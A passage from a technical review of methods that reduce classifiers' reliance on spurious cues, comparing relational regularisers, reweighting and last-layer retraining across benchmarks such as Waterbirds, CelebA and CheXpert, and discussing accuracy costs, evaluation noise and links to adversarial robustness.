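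The benchmark has since become a source of reference scores. Park and colleagues' figures for ordinary training and Group DRO on MetaShift, CivilComments and MultiNLI match the benchmark's to the decimal. SCER's small leads on those datasets therefore seem to be over scores that other people produced with their own tuning.

### Distance correlation on medical images

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested penalties that count as relational here because each can only be computed over a whole batch. Their network reduces an image to four numbers. Two are used to predict the disease and two to predict the cue, and a penalty discourages any statistical dependence between the pairs.

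One such penalty is *distance correlation*. For every pair of images i and j in a batch of N, it takes the distance between their disease halves and the distance between their cue halves. After centring both tables of distances to get A and B, it computes

$$\mathrm{dCov}^2=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}B_{ij}$$

and rescales the result. The penalty is high if images that are far apart in one half also tend to be far apart in the other. For the underlying distributions, it is zero only if the two halves are independent.

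There were three tasks:

- Morpho-MNIST: telling the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with stroke thickness as the cue.
- CheXpert: detecting fluid around the lungs, with the patient's sex as the cue.
- OCT (retinal scans): detecting drusen, which are deposits under the retina, with an artificial image filter as the cue.

In training, 95% of images followed the link between label and cue. The hardest test reversed the link, so 95% of its images had combinations of label and cue that were rare in training. The table gives the area under the ROC curve on that test, in per cent, averaged over five training runs on different splits of the data. Rebalancing repeats images with rare combinations. The last column shows how often a simple classifier could tell a patient's sex from the disease half of the CheXpert representation; chance is 50%.

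| Method | Morpho-MNIST | CheXpert | OCT | Sex recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88 | 46 | 74 | 85 |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 | 67 |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 | 76 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 98 | 85 | 98 | 54 |
| MMD | 91 | 49 | 82 | 82 |
| MMD and rebalancing | 97 | 77 | 93 | 60 |

On CheXpert, rebalancing gains 38 points and distance correlation gains 3. Using both adds one point to rebalancing alone, which is well within the variation between runs. On OCT, the combination adds 8 points and hardly varies between runs, while rebalancing alone has a standard deviation of 9 points, so it must have done badly in some runs. The combination also removes nearly all trace of the patient's sex from the disease half of the representation, which rebalancing does not, but this has almost no effect on the CheXpert score.

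Müller and Berens suggest that MMD did poorly because kernels are sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler explanation is that their MMD term compares the distribution of the disease half with that of the cue half, and two variables can have the same distribution without being independent. The penalty would be about zero even if both halves were exact copies of the cue, because their distributions would match. These results are therefore weak evidence about the MMD penalties described earlier, which compare images that have different cue values.

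The gains also depended heavily on how strongly the cue was linked to the label in training. On Morpho-MNIST, no method gained much until more than 85% of the images with one cue value shared a label. At 98%, the best methods gained 25 to 30 points. Standard benchmarks have strong links that favour these methods, with 95% in Waterbirds and 99.5% in Colored MNIST.

The benchmark isn't fully independent. In an earlier paper on retinal images, Müller and Berens had themselves proposed distance correlation for separating features, and the combination that includes it performed best.

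### Training with eight minority images

Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender's *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* uses much less data. They cut four image datasets to 1,000 images each, 800 for training and 200 for validation, and made two versions of each. A minority group made up 1% of the images, or eight for training and two for validation. A fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, kept its natural mix, in which follicle size is a cue for maturity. The test sets were mostly much larger, with at least 400 images per group in three of the five datasets.

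They took a ResNet-18 that relied on the cue and tried to correct it in five ways. Last-layer retraining and Group DRO are familiar from earlier sections. The others were:

- P-ClArC, which estimates the direction of the cue in the representation and removes it by projection.
- RR-ClArC, which penalises the network for responding to that direction.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which edits each image until the network's prediction flips. A teacher checks whether the class has really changed. If it hasn't, the edited image joins the training set with its original label.

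RR-ClArC comes closest to a relational regulariser. In the version that usually worked best, the cue's direction v is the covariance between representation and cue label, divided by the variance of the label. For a yes-or-no cue, this works out as the difference between the average representations with and without the cue, within one class. SCER starts from the same difference. The RR-ClArC penalty is then

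$$\big(\nabla_a f(a)\cdot v\big)^2$$

where a is the representation and f the network's output computed from it. Unlike SCER, RR-ClArC estimates the direction once, before the correction starts.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over all nine versions, when the methods that need cue labels had the true ones.

| Method | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7 | 22.3 |
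| Last-layer retraining | 68.8 | 35.8 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 48.4 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 47.9 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 60.5 |
| CFKD | 84.1 | 63.4 |

Every method helps on average, even with eight minority images. The ranking is less reliable. Bender is one of CFKD's inventors, and CFKD's teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, which none of the other methods could use. Last-layer retraining was handicapped because it had to reuse training images, typically 32 of them, instead of the held-out images it normally uses. In most cases the network already classified these images perfectly, so the loss was close to zero and there was almost nothing to learn from. Last-layer retraining gained 10 points on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group and the network still misclassified some of them.

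The study also unintentionally shows how noisy its results are. Delzer and Bender repeated the experiments with cue labels inferred by SpRAy, the heat-map clustering method. On one version of a synthetic dataset, only three of the 1,000 inferred labels differed from the true ones. Yet with the inferred labels, RR-ClArC's average accuracy over groups rose from 79.6% to 86.8%, and its worst-group accuracy from 53.6% to 75.2%. Slightly worse labels can't explain a 22-point improvement, so it must be mostly chance. Many of the differences between methods in the study are smaller than 22 points.

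### Correct-N-Contrast against a classification tree

In June 2026, Garg and colleagues compared their classification tree, NCT, with eight competing methods on five datasets. They took the Correct-N-Contrast scores for Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST directly from the paper by Zhang and colleagues, so the comparison does not retest Correct-N-Contrast on those three datasets. NCT scores slightly below Correct-N-Contrast on Waterbirds (88.0% against 88.5%) and further below it on CelebA (86.1% against 88.8%) and Colored MNIST (72.9% against 77.4%), though NCT uses no cue labels for validation.

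Only ISIC and undersampled MNIST involved a new run of Correct-N-Contrast. In this version of ISIC, the spurious cue is a coloured patch beside many benign lesions, and the score is the area under the ROC curve. Undersampled MNIST has very few eights in its training set, and the score is worst-group accuracy.

| Method | ISIC, all lesions | ISIC, excluding patches | Undersampled MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
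| Ordinary training | 95.7 | 92.2 | 93.9 |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 95.1 | 91.5 | 92.8 |
| Last-layer retraining | 95.7 | 92.2 | 97.1 |
| NCT | 95.9 | 92.4 | 93.7 |

Correct-N-Contrast does slightly worse than ordinary training in every column, though always by less than one standard deviation. Poor tuning probably isn't the reason, because an automated search arrived at the same contrastive weight, temperature and numbers of positives and negatives that Zhang and colleagues had used for Waterbirds. More likely, there was little to correct, since ordinary training already scored above 90% on all three measures. The ordinary-training scores also come from another paper, so small differences could reflect a different training set-up. The result is evidence that Correct-N-Contrast doesn't help when the shortcut does little harm. The comparison did not retest Waterbirds or CelebA, so it is not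 evidence for or against the large gains reported there.

### Choosing settings without cue labels

Correct-N-Contrast and many other methods that train without cue labels still use them on validation data. Yang and colleagues measured how much worst-group accuracy is lost without these labels. For many trained models, they compared the stopping point each selection rule would choose with the one that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on the test set. The table gives the loss in percentage points.

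| Rule for choosing when to stop | Mean of six datasets | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on the worst class | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Highest average of class accuracies | 2.7 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 15.0 | 18.6 | 30.9 |

Overall accuracy is a very poor guide, but worst-class accuracy works nearly as well as cue labels and needs only class labels. It probably works well because the worst group often belongs to the rarer class, as blond men do in CelebA.

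Selecting models by worst-class accuracy would not work on every dataset. If the Waterbirds validation images had the same mix of groups as the training set, a model that used only the background would classify 95.0% of waterbirds and 95.0% of landbirds correctly. Its worst-class accuracy would be 95.0%, even though its worst-group accuracy would be zero. It would therefore be chosen over a model that ignored backgrounds and classified 92% of every group correctly. The real Waterbirds validation set avoids this problem only because its backgrounds are evenly split.

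Cue labels aren't enough either if the groups are tiny. With two validation images per minority group, as in Delzer and Bender's experiments, a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A poor model that classifies 30% of a minority group correctly has a 9% chance of getting both images right. Among 20 such models, if their errors were independent, the chance that at least one gets both right is 85%. A good model that classifies 80% of the group correctly has a 36% chance of getting at least one image wrong.

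Choosing settings by validation accuracy sometimes led to worse test accuracy. On one version of CelebA, validation accuracy for P-ClArC was highest when the projection came after the first layer, but test accuracy was highest when it came after the sixth. On the follicles, a different way of estimating the cue's direction would have raised test accuracy from 76.6% to 81.1%, but validation accuracy was higher for the worse option. Delzer and Bender suggest that Group DRO and last-layer retraining suffered less from this problem because they have few settings, which leaves fewer chances to pick a model that scored well by luck. This is a concern for relational regularisers such as Correct-N-Contrast, which has a weight, a temperature, numbers of positives and negatives, and all the settings of its first model.

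### Small test groups and unequal comparisons

Noise in the test set gets less attention. If the CelebA test set has the same proportions as the training set, it contains about 170 blond men. For a method that classifies 89% of them correctly, the standard error is 2.4 points. SCER's lead over Correct-N-Contrast on CelebA, 91.4% against 88.8%, would then amount to four or five photographs. Repeating the training with new random seeds doesn't measure this uncertainty, because every run uses the same test images.

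Some groups are even smaller. On the follicle dataset, four of the five methods tested by Delzer and Bender have a worst-group accuracy of 66.7%, and last-layer retraining has 70.8%. Those figures are consistent with 16 and 17 correct answers out of 24, so last-layer retraining may be ahead by only one image. Delzer and Bender also trained only one starting network per dataset, so we can't tell how much the results depend on that network.

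Scores from different laboratories vary even more. In the papers already described, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranges from 60.0% to 74.9% for ordinary training and from 78.6% to 91.6% for Group DRO. A lead of 3 points over a score copied from another paper therefore means very little. Part of the spread comes from differences in pretraining. Yang and colleagues found consistent gains in worst-group accuracy when they pretrained on larger and more varied image collections without changing the method.

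### Reweighting and last-layer retraining

Simple methods can nearly match relational ones. On CheXpert, reweighted logistic regression scored 71.0% against SpurCon's 73.0%, and rebalancing came within a point of the best combination that Müller and Berens tested.

Yang and colleagues found something similar without using any cue labels. On their CheXpert task, which was to detect any abnormality, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 41.7%. Sampling equally from the two classes raised this to 74.3%. Much of the apparent shortcut problem in that dataset is therefore a shortage of one class, which a relational penalty isn't designed to fix.

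Last-layer retraining was the best method in the strictest setting, with an average worst-group accuracy of 66.2%, 6.3 points above ordinary training. The gain came from four datasets: 34 points on CheXpert, 20 on Waterbirds, 16 on CelebA and 11 on a second X-ray dataset. On the other eight, accuracy fell by about half a point on average. The Waterbirds result may have benefited from the even split of backgrounds in the held-out images.

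Group reweighting and Group DRO need cue labels, so when nobody has recorded the cue, the natural comparison for Correct-N-Contrast is Just Train Twice. A Colored MNIST test gave both methods the same colour labels, which isolates what comparing samples adds. Correct-N-Contrast led by 2.2 points with perfect labels and by 7.5 with a tenth of them randomised, which suggests that comparing samples adds more when the cue labels are poor. However, the test used only one dataset and was run by the method's inventors.

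Just Train Twice has been hard to reproduce. Its paper reports worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. Yang and colleagues got 71.2% and 48.3% without cue labels for validation, and their CelebA figure is 9 points below what they got with ordinary training. This may be because it is hard to stop training the first model at the right moment. Correct-N-Contrast has the same difficulty, but Yang and colleagues did not include it in their benchmark.

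### Several cues at once

Nearly all of these tests involve one known cue. *Whac-a-Mole* (2023) found that reducing a model's reliance on one cue can strengthen its reliance on another.

To see how, suppose the label is +1 or −1, and two cues each match it 95% of the time, independently of each other. The core feature equals the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so it gives 84% accuracy on its own. We fit a linear model by least squares, first with all three features and then with a penalty strong enough to make the model ignore the first cue.

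| | Both cues available | First cue removed |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on core feature | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Weight on first cue | 0.45 | 0 |
| Weight on second cue | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy when only the first cue is wrong | 84% | nearly 100% |
| Accuracy when only the second cue is wrong | 84% | nearly 0% |

Before the correction, the two cues cancel whenever they disagree, which leaves the decision to the core feature. After it, nothing offsets the second cue, so it determines almost every decision. But accuracy would look excellent if measured only on groups defined by the first cue.

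Real datasets contain such second cues even when researchers build them to have only one. In Delzer and Bender's slides of breast cancer tissue, the intended cue was the colour cast of each hospital's images, but the clustering picked out a black bar across some images instead. The bar happened to occur in only one class of their sample. On CelebA, the clusters followed background colour more than gender. Delzer and Bender had no labels for the bar or the backgrounds, so they could not check whether the corrected models had come to rely on either.

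In medicine, several spurious cues often share one cause. Müller and Berens point to a widely used collection of chest X-rays for detecting COVID-19, in which almost all positive cases came from a single source. Models trained on it used side markers, annotations and image borders, all of which revealed the source. A method that compares X-rays with and without a side marker would not reduce reliance on annotations or borders. Comparing X-rays that share a diagnosis but come from different sources could reduce reliance on all three cues, but only if each source had supplied both positive and negative cases.

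Mertia and colleagues reached 81.2% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, the best result so far for a relational method on data with two spurious cues. Their method does not specify any cue, but they knew which two the benchmark would test.

### Shifts that nobody planned for

Worst-group accuracy measures how well a model copes with a new mix of familiar groups. A hospital that buys a new scanner also needs the model to work on images from a scanner that produced none of the training data. Yang and colleagues call this attribute generalisation and tested it on three datasets. ImageNetBG changes the backgrounds of everyday objects, Living17 tests on kinds of animal missing from training, and NICO++ includes some combinations of object and setting with no training images.

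They found no consistent progress on any of the three. Balancing the data for the final layer had gained 8.1 points on spurious correlations but lost 0.4 points here. The largest gain was on Living17, where retraining the final layer with class weights raised worst-group accuracy from 27.7% to 33.1%, but the same method did slightly worse than ordinary training on NICO++. Because the table compares so many methods, the best score on each dataset is partly luck.

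The relational methods did no better. In the version of the benchmark with cue labels, LISA lowered worst-group accuracy on ImageNetBG from 81.0% to 76.1%, and the MMD penalty left it almost unchanged. On NICO++, LISA gained 5.1 points, but random mixup gained the same amount, so choosing which samples to pair added nothing. On Living-17, Zhang and Ré's contrastive adapter also did worse than an ordinary one.

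The inventors' own tests are somewhat more encouraging. InterpoLL gained 3.1 points on the unfamiliar datasets of GLUE-X, and LatentDR gained 2.8 points across its five benchmarks, though random mixup achieved part of that gain. These gains are small next to the 20 or 40 points that relational methods gain on Waterbirds and CelebA, where the test changes the same cue the method was built to weaken.

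## What do these regularisers cost in ordinary accuracy?

A model that ignores a spurious cue gives up information that helps on in-distribution data. Suppose the core feature matches the label in 85% of samples and the cue in 95%, and the two err independently for a given label. When they disagree, the cue is right 77% of the time, so the most accurate in-distribution rule follows the cue and scores 95%. A rule that uses only the core feature scores 85%. No training method can remove this 10-point loss of accuracy, because it comes from the features.

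The second rule is more accurate once the cue matches the label less than 85% of the time. If the cue becomes uninformative, the first rule's accuracy drops to 50%, while the second's stays at 85%.

There is no loss of ordinary accuracy when the core feature alone determines the label, and the loss can be small in intermediate cases. In the earlier example with two cues, the core feature alone gives 84% accuracy when its noise has a standard deviation of 1, while the best combination with one 95% cue gives 96%. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the figures are 97.7% and 99.2%, because the cue now matters only for a few ambiguous samples. Waterbirds should be close to the case with no loss, since the bird determines the label apart from some labelling errors. The loss should be larger when a collapsed lung is barely visible on an X-ray, because a chest tube is then real evidence.

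### Why a cue can help even when the core feature is enough

With limited data, a model may benefit from using the cue even if a perfect model would ignore it. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse linear regression in which the label depends only on the core features, plus noise. They measure reliance on the cue by keeping a sample's cue, replacing its core features with those of an unrelated sample, and calculating how strongly the model's output still varies with the original label.

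Bombari and Mondelli study models with a *ridge* penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. With no penalty and more samples than features, the model does not rely on the cue on average, but label noise makes its weights unreliable. A small penalty steadies the weights and lowers the in-distribution test loss, but it also moves weight onto the cue. They prove that, with enough samples and uncorrelated core features of equal variance, the λ with the lowest in-distribution loss falls in a range where reliance on the cue is positive and still rises with λ.

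Suppose a model has two features, a core feature that equals the label and a cue that has a correlation of 0.9 with it, both with variance 1. Without a penalty, the weights are 1 on the core feature and 0 on the cue. With λ = 0.1 they become 0.725 and 0.225, because two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large one. The mean squared error rises from 0 to 0.015 while the correlation holds, and to 0.126 if the cue becomes independent of the core feature. The penalty has no benefit in this noiseless case, but with noisy labels and few samples, it can make the weights vary less from sample to sample and so reduce the error by more than the 0.015 it adds.

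Bombari and Mondelli found the same pattern in photographs of boats and trucks. When they made the backgrounds harder to learn, the model relied on them less and its in-distribution loss rose. They also prove that a very wide model with random, fixed hidden units behaves like ridge regression even at λ = 0, so large networks may rely on the cue without an explicit penalty.

The ridge penalty is not relational, and the theorem does not quantify how much accuracy a relational regulariser would lose. But it implies that tuning on in-distribution validation data will tend to select a model that relies somewhat on the cue. A method that removes this reliance can then score lower on such data, even for a task like Waterbirds.

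*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) identifies another source of lost accuracy, which can occur even without noise. When there is too little data to determine a model's weights, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and removing a feature changes which set training selects. Suppose the label is $z_1+2z_2$, the cue is $z_1+z_2$, and $z_2$ is zero in all the training data. The smallest weights that fit are 0.5 on $z_1$ and 0.5 on the cue. On a new sample with $z_1=0$ and $z_2=1$, the right answer is 2. The model predicts 0.5 with the cue and 0 without it, so removing the cue increases the error. If the label were $z_1-2z_2$, removing the cue would reduce the error. The effect also depends on the test samples, so some groups can lose accuracy while others gain it.

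### What "average accuracy" measures

Some papers weight average accuracy by each group's share of the training data and others do not, and this choice can determine whether a method appears to lower or raise accuracy. For example, a model that gets 90% of every Waterbirds group right scores 90% either way. The background-only rule scores 95% with the training weights and 50% without them, so the model is 5 points worse than the rule on the weighted average and 40 points better on the unweighted one.

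Published comparisons contain the same reversal. Zhang and colleagues report an average accuracy on Waterbirds of 91.2% for LfF, which reweights samples using a deliberately biased model. This is 6.1 points below ordinary training. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* reports 91.9% for LfF, 1.2 points above ordinary training. LfF's score is nearly the same in both papers, but the score for ordinary training drops from 97.3% to 90.7%, presumably because the second paper does not reweight the test set.

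Only the training-weighted figure measures the cost on familiar data. Nadir and colleagues publish both figures for SpurCon. In the table, "plain" means logistic regression on the unchanged representation, except for the generated images of one or two holes, where it means the standard supervised contrastive loss. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Training mix, plain | Training mix, SpurCon | Test mix, plain | Test mix, SpurCon |
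|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 98.0 | 96.6 | 84.3 | 92.0 |
| Waterbirds | 97.4 | 97.5 | 89.0 | 94.5 |
| CheXpert | 75.9 | 85.1 | 63.9 | 80.7 |
| ISIC 2020 | 98.2 | 79.9 | 98.2 | 80.3 |

On the generated images, SpurCon loses 1.4 points by one average and gains 7.7 by the other.

### The losses of Correct-N-Contrast

Correct-N-Contrast has the largest consistent losses in accuracy. The table gives average accuracy in per cent from Zhang and colleagues. It leaves out Colored MNIST because that dataset's test colours are random, so its average accuracy is already an out-of-distribution score.

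| Dataset | Ordinary training | Correct-N-Contrast | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 | 90.9 | 89.3 | 92.0 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 89.9 | 88.1 | 93.9 |
| CivilComments | 92.1 | 81.7 | 91.1 | 89.0 |

Correct-N-Contrast loses 6.4, 5.0 and 10.4 points of average accuracy. If both Waterbirds averages weight each group by its share of the training data, as ordinary training's 97.3% must, then the error rate on the most typical images, landbirds on land, at least doubles. These images make up 73% of the weight. Ordinary training can misclassify at most 3.7% of them, while Correct-N-Contrast must misclassify at least 8.2%, because its accuracy on every other group is at least 88.5%.

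Most of that loss looks avoidable. When Sagawa and colleagues trained Group DRO on Waterbirds with a strong penalty on large weights, average accuracy was 96.6%, only 0.7 points below ordinary training, and worst-group accuracy was 84.6%. When they stopped training early instead, average accuracy was 3.4 points lower, at 93.2%, and worst-group accuracy was only 1.4 points higher, at 86.0%. Zhang and colleagues chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which favours a setting that gains a little on the worst group however much it loses on the others.

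The choice of pairs also affects average accuracy, at least on Waterbirds. Accuracy was 96.8% with pairs chosen by class alone, 95.6% when only the positives had to differ in the inferred cue, and 90.9% under the full rule, which also requires negatives to share the cue. One would expect this trade-off, since stricter pairs remove more of the cue.

CelebA doesn't fit that account. Training on pairs chosen by class alone already gave an average accuracy of only 90.4% there, so nearly all of the 5-point loss was present before gender was used to choose pairs. Class balance is a more likely cause. Each batch combines an anchor and its positives with negatives from the other class. If the two sets are about equal in size, as they were on Waterbirds, about half the faces in a batch are blond, compared with 15% in the data. A network trained on such batches will classify too many faces as blond.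 Shifting the decision threshold could correct this without bringing back any reliance on gender.

Errors in the inferred cue labels further lower average accuracy. With true labels, it rose to 92.4% on Waterbirds and 92.6% on CelebA. The CelebA gain was 2.7 points, but worst-group accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, so measuring only worst-group accuracy would miss most of the harm from mislabelled cues.

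The 10-point loss on CivilComments is the hardest to justify, since Just Train Twice reached about the same worst-group accuracy and lost one point. That loss may be specific to the set-up, however. When Korakakis and colleagues reran Correct-N-Contrast on CivilComments, its average accuracy was 83.5%, 1.7 points below the 85.2% from ordinary training.

### Methods that report little or no loss

Korakakis and colleagues say that InterpoLL preserves accuracy on majority examples, and their results mostly support this. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, which for the three sentence-pair tasks (MultiNLI, FEVER and QQP) is the mean accuracy on in-distribution data.

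| Dataset | Ordinary training | InterpoLL | Correct-N-Contrast | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-pair tasks | 87.8 | 87.4 | 85.6 | 87.1 |
| CivilComments | 85.2 | 84.7 | 83.5 | 82.1 |
| FDCL18 (abusive tweets) | 81.3 | 78.8 | 75.6 | 76.2 |

InterpoLL loses about half a point on the first two rows, which is comparable to the variation between runs. The 2.5-point loss on FDCL18 is real, though smaller than that of any of the nine competing methods. The losses may be small partly because InterpoLL only weakens the cue, so the model can still use it a little.

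On Waterbirds, SpurCon matches the plain classifier's in-distribution accuracy with the help of species labels. This is good evidence that a model can become more robust without losing in-distribution accuracy when the core feature is enough to predict the class.

On CheXpert, SpurCon scored 85.1% on the training mix and the plain classifier 75.9%, but this baseline is so weak that the gain is little evidence of how much accuracy a model loses by ignoring support devices. In that mix, 97.3% of scans show either both a collapsed lung and a device or neither, so a classifier that predicted a collapsed lung exactly when a device was present would score 97.3%. Ordinary training should have picked up such a strong shortcut, and the same representations separate scans with and without devices very well. Something other than the cue must therefore have held the plain classifier back, perhaps a difference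 between the training and test scans.

The 18-point accuracy loss on ISIC, by contrast, overstates the damage. Of the 6,345 test lesions, 6,230 are benign, so a program that always answered "benign" would score 98.2%, the same as the plain classifier. SpurCon's 80.3% corresponds to roughly 1,200 false alarms, but it finds at least 75 of the 115 malignant lesions. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed melanoma is than a false alarm. The area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on the decision threshold, fell only from 86.3% to 84.8%, and this 1.5-point drop is a fairer estimate of what the representation lost.

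### When regularisation suppresses core features

The accuracy losses described so far come from losing the spurious cue. A regulariser can also reduce accuracy by damaging the core features. Hong and colleagues studied when this happens. They divide a model's inputs into known concepts, unknown concepts and shortcuts. Known concepts are features that an expert has confirmed as causes of the outcome, such as a bird's beak. Unknown concepts are real causes that nobody has listed. A pretrained network extracts these from the image, mixed in with the shortcuts. A final linear layer combines all three sets, and the regulariser penalises that layer's weights.

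| Penalty | What it adds to the loss |
|---|---|
| L1 (lasso) | The absolute weights on unknown concepts and shortcuts |
| L2 (ridge) | The squares of the same weights |
| EYE | A combination of L1 and L2 that favours known concepts |
| Causal | Squared weights, each divided by the estimated probability that the feature is a cause |
| Causal effect | Squared weights, each divided by the feature's estimated effect on the outcome |

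L1 can favour the shortcut because a shortcut may summarise several causes. Suppose the outcome is C + U, one known and one unknown concept, and the shortcut is 0.6C + 0.8U. If L1 covers all the weights, as it does in this part of Hong and colleagues' analysis, putting a weight t on the shortcut adds t to the penalty but lets the weights on the concepts fall by a total of 1.4t, so the model moves towards the shortcut. If the shortcut were 0.4C + 0.5U, the concept weights would fall by only 0.9t and the shortcut would get no weight. In general, with positive coefficients, L1 removes the shortcut when the coefficients add up to 1 or less. Hong and colleagues conclude that standardising the data guarantees this. That cannot be right for independent concepts, because standardising makes the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. The first shortcut meets that condition, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1,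 but its coefficients add up to 1.4.

In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, L2 raised the cue's weight from 0 to 0.225, which contradicts their claim that L2 never increases the absolute weight on a shortcut. Their proof shows that certain combinations of features shrink, not that each feature's weight does.

Their experiments are consistent with the counterexample. They generated data from two known and two unknown concepts and varied how strongly the shortcut correlated with the unknown ones. The table shows the mean squared error on test data in which the shortcut is random.

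| Correlation in training | No penalty | L1 | L2 | EYE | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 1.02 | 2.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 5.89 | 0.00 |

At a correlation of 0.41, the error with L2 is six times the error with no penalty. Training error stays below 0.0001 throughout, so a user would not see the problem there. The causal-effect penalty succeeds in every case, but Hong and colleagues set the effects by hand, at 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, which in effect told the model which feature to drop.

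All the penalties tested worked in a linear model when the shortcut correlated only with known concepts, because the model could get the same information from features with little or no penalty. When the shortcut correlated with unknown concepts, the penalty applied equally to both, and L1 and EYE pushed the weights of the real causes close to zero. In a small neural network, the penalties were less effective even when the shortcut correlated only with known concepts.

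Results on real data followed the same pattern. On a two-class Colored MNIST, where the known concepts were enough to recognise the digit, a wide range of penalty strengths removed reliance on colour without harming accuracy. On MultiNLI, strengths above 0.01 reduced reliance on negation words but also made predictions worse. Hong and colleagues suggest that the known concepts were not enough to solve that harder task once the penalty had suppressed other concepts.

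### Does this apply to comparisons between samples?

The five penalties can all be calculated without comparing samples, so none of them is relational. Three need only the model's weights, and the other two also need an estimate of causal effects. Correct-N-Contrast and MMD penalties act on differences between chosen samples, whatever the size of the weights, so they have no direct counterpart to L1's bias toward a compact summary.

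The suppression of real causes does carry over when a core feature varies with the cue within a class. In the earlier example of ducks and gulls, species cancelled out of the group means because both were equally common on both backgrounds. If ducks instead make up 80% of the waterbirds on water and 20% of those on land, and species is coded as +1 and −1, the means differ by 1.2 in species. This adds 1.44 to the squared distance, alongside 4 for the background, so the penalty also discourages the network from representing species. That is harmful only if the network needs different features to recognise ducks and gulls as waterbirds.

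Medical images are more worrying because treatment depends on the severity of the disease. A model that ignores chest tubes might still detect 95% of collapsed lungs in scans with a tube and 75% in scans without one, only because the untreated collapses are smaller and harder to see. A penalty on the difference between these groups would be positive even though the model doesn't use the cue. If the model cannot improve on the small collapses, it can reduce the penalty only by doing worse on the large ones.

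Surner and colleagues found a 4-point drop in average accuracy with edited CelebA faces, which is consistent with this kind of damage. Even two scans of the same patient may differ in the disease as well as the chest tube, because the tube is meant to re-expand the lung.

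## Do they also protect against adversarial examples?

A model that ignores backgrounds may still fail when an attacker makes small, well-chosen changes to an image's pixels. A remedy for spurious cues would help against such attacks if the two weaknesses shared a cause. In *Be Persistent*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024) argue that they do, tracing adversarial examples, poor performance in new domains and bias against minority groups to shortcut learning. They hope for a single solution to all three. Their main experiments cover biased classifiers and training images altered to stop networks learning from them. Neither case involves an attack on a trained model, so these experiments do not test the adversarial part of the hypothesis.

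### Fragile features

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, provide more direct evidence. They looked for patterns that predict the label but that tiny changes can reverse, using a test from earlier work on natural photographs:

1. Train a network on medical images.
2. Take each training image it classifies correctly and change it slightly, so that the network assigns it to a randomly chosen class. No pixel value may change by more than 4/255 of its range.
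3. Label the changed image with that class. To a radiologist it looks like the original image with the wrong label.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new network scored 59.2% on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where chance is 50%. The faint patterns therefore carry real information about the class. The hypothesis is right to this extent, since ordinary training does not penalize a model for using these patterns, just as it does not penalize one for using backgrounds.

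*Adversarial training*, the standard defence, attacks the training images at every step and trains the model on the results. On the tissue slides, it lowered accuracy on clean images from 88.6% to 76.1% but raised accuracy on corrupted ones from 24.9% to 45.8%. Accuracy on corrupted images rose on four of the five datasets. But corruptions such as blur, noise and compression disturb fine patterns and leave most spurious cues in place. For example, a metal token that identifies the hospital is still visible in a slightly blurred X-ray.

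### Why a background is different

Whether a feature is spurious and whether it is easy to alter are separate questions. These illustrative examples cover the four combinations:

| | Link with the label holds elsewhere | Link with the label changes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to alter with small changes | A bird's overall shape | A lake behind the bird |
| Easy to alter with small changes | Fine texture in the feathers | A scanner's faint noise pattern |

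A relational regulariser aimed at backgrounds reduces reliance on the cues in the right-hand column, while adversarial training reduces reliance on the fragile cues in the bottom row. The regulariser may help a little against adversarial examples, because a network can detect a lake through fragile details that an attacker could change. But even if the model stops relying on the lake, an attacker can still exploit many other features, such as feather texture.

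### Latent Feature Relation Consistency

Relational terms can also target attacks directly. Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Feature Relation Consistency for Adversarial Robustness*, found that images of the same class have more similar representations when clean than when under attack. Their method, LFRC, adds a penalty to adversarial training to make the two patterns of similarity match.

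For each batch of B images, the method makes an attacked copy of every image with projected gradient descent (PGD). This takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and keeps every pixel within 8/255 of its original value. LFRC then computes the cosine similarity $M_{ij}$ between the representations of every two clean images, and $M'_{ij}$ between those of their attacked copies. The penalty is

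$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LFRC}}=\frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i,j}\exp\big(|M'_{ij}-M_{ij}|\big)$$

Suppose two cat images have a similarity of 0.9, and the attack lowers it to 0.5. That pair contributes $e^{0.4}\approx 1.49$ to the penalty, compared with 1 if the similarity had stayed the same. The total loss is the classification loss on the attacked images plus 100 times the penalty.

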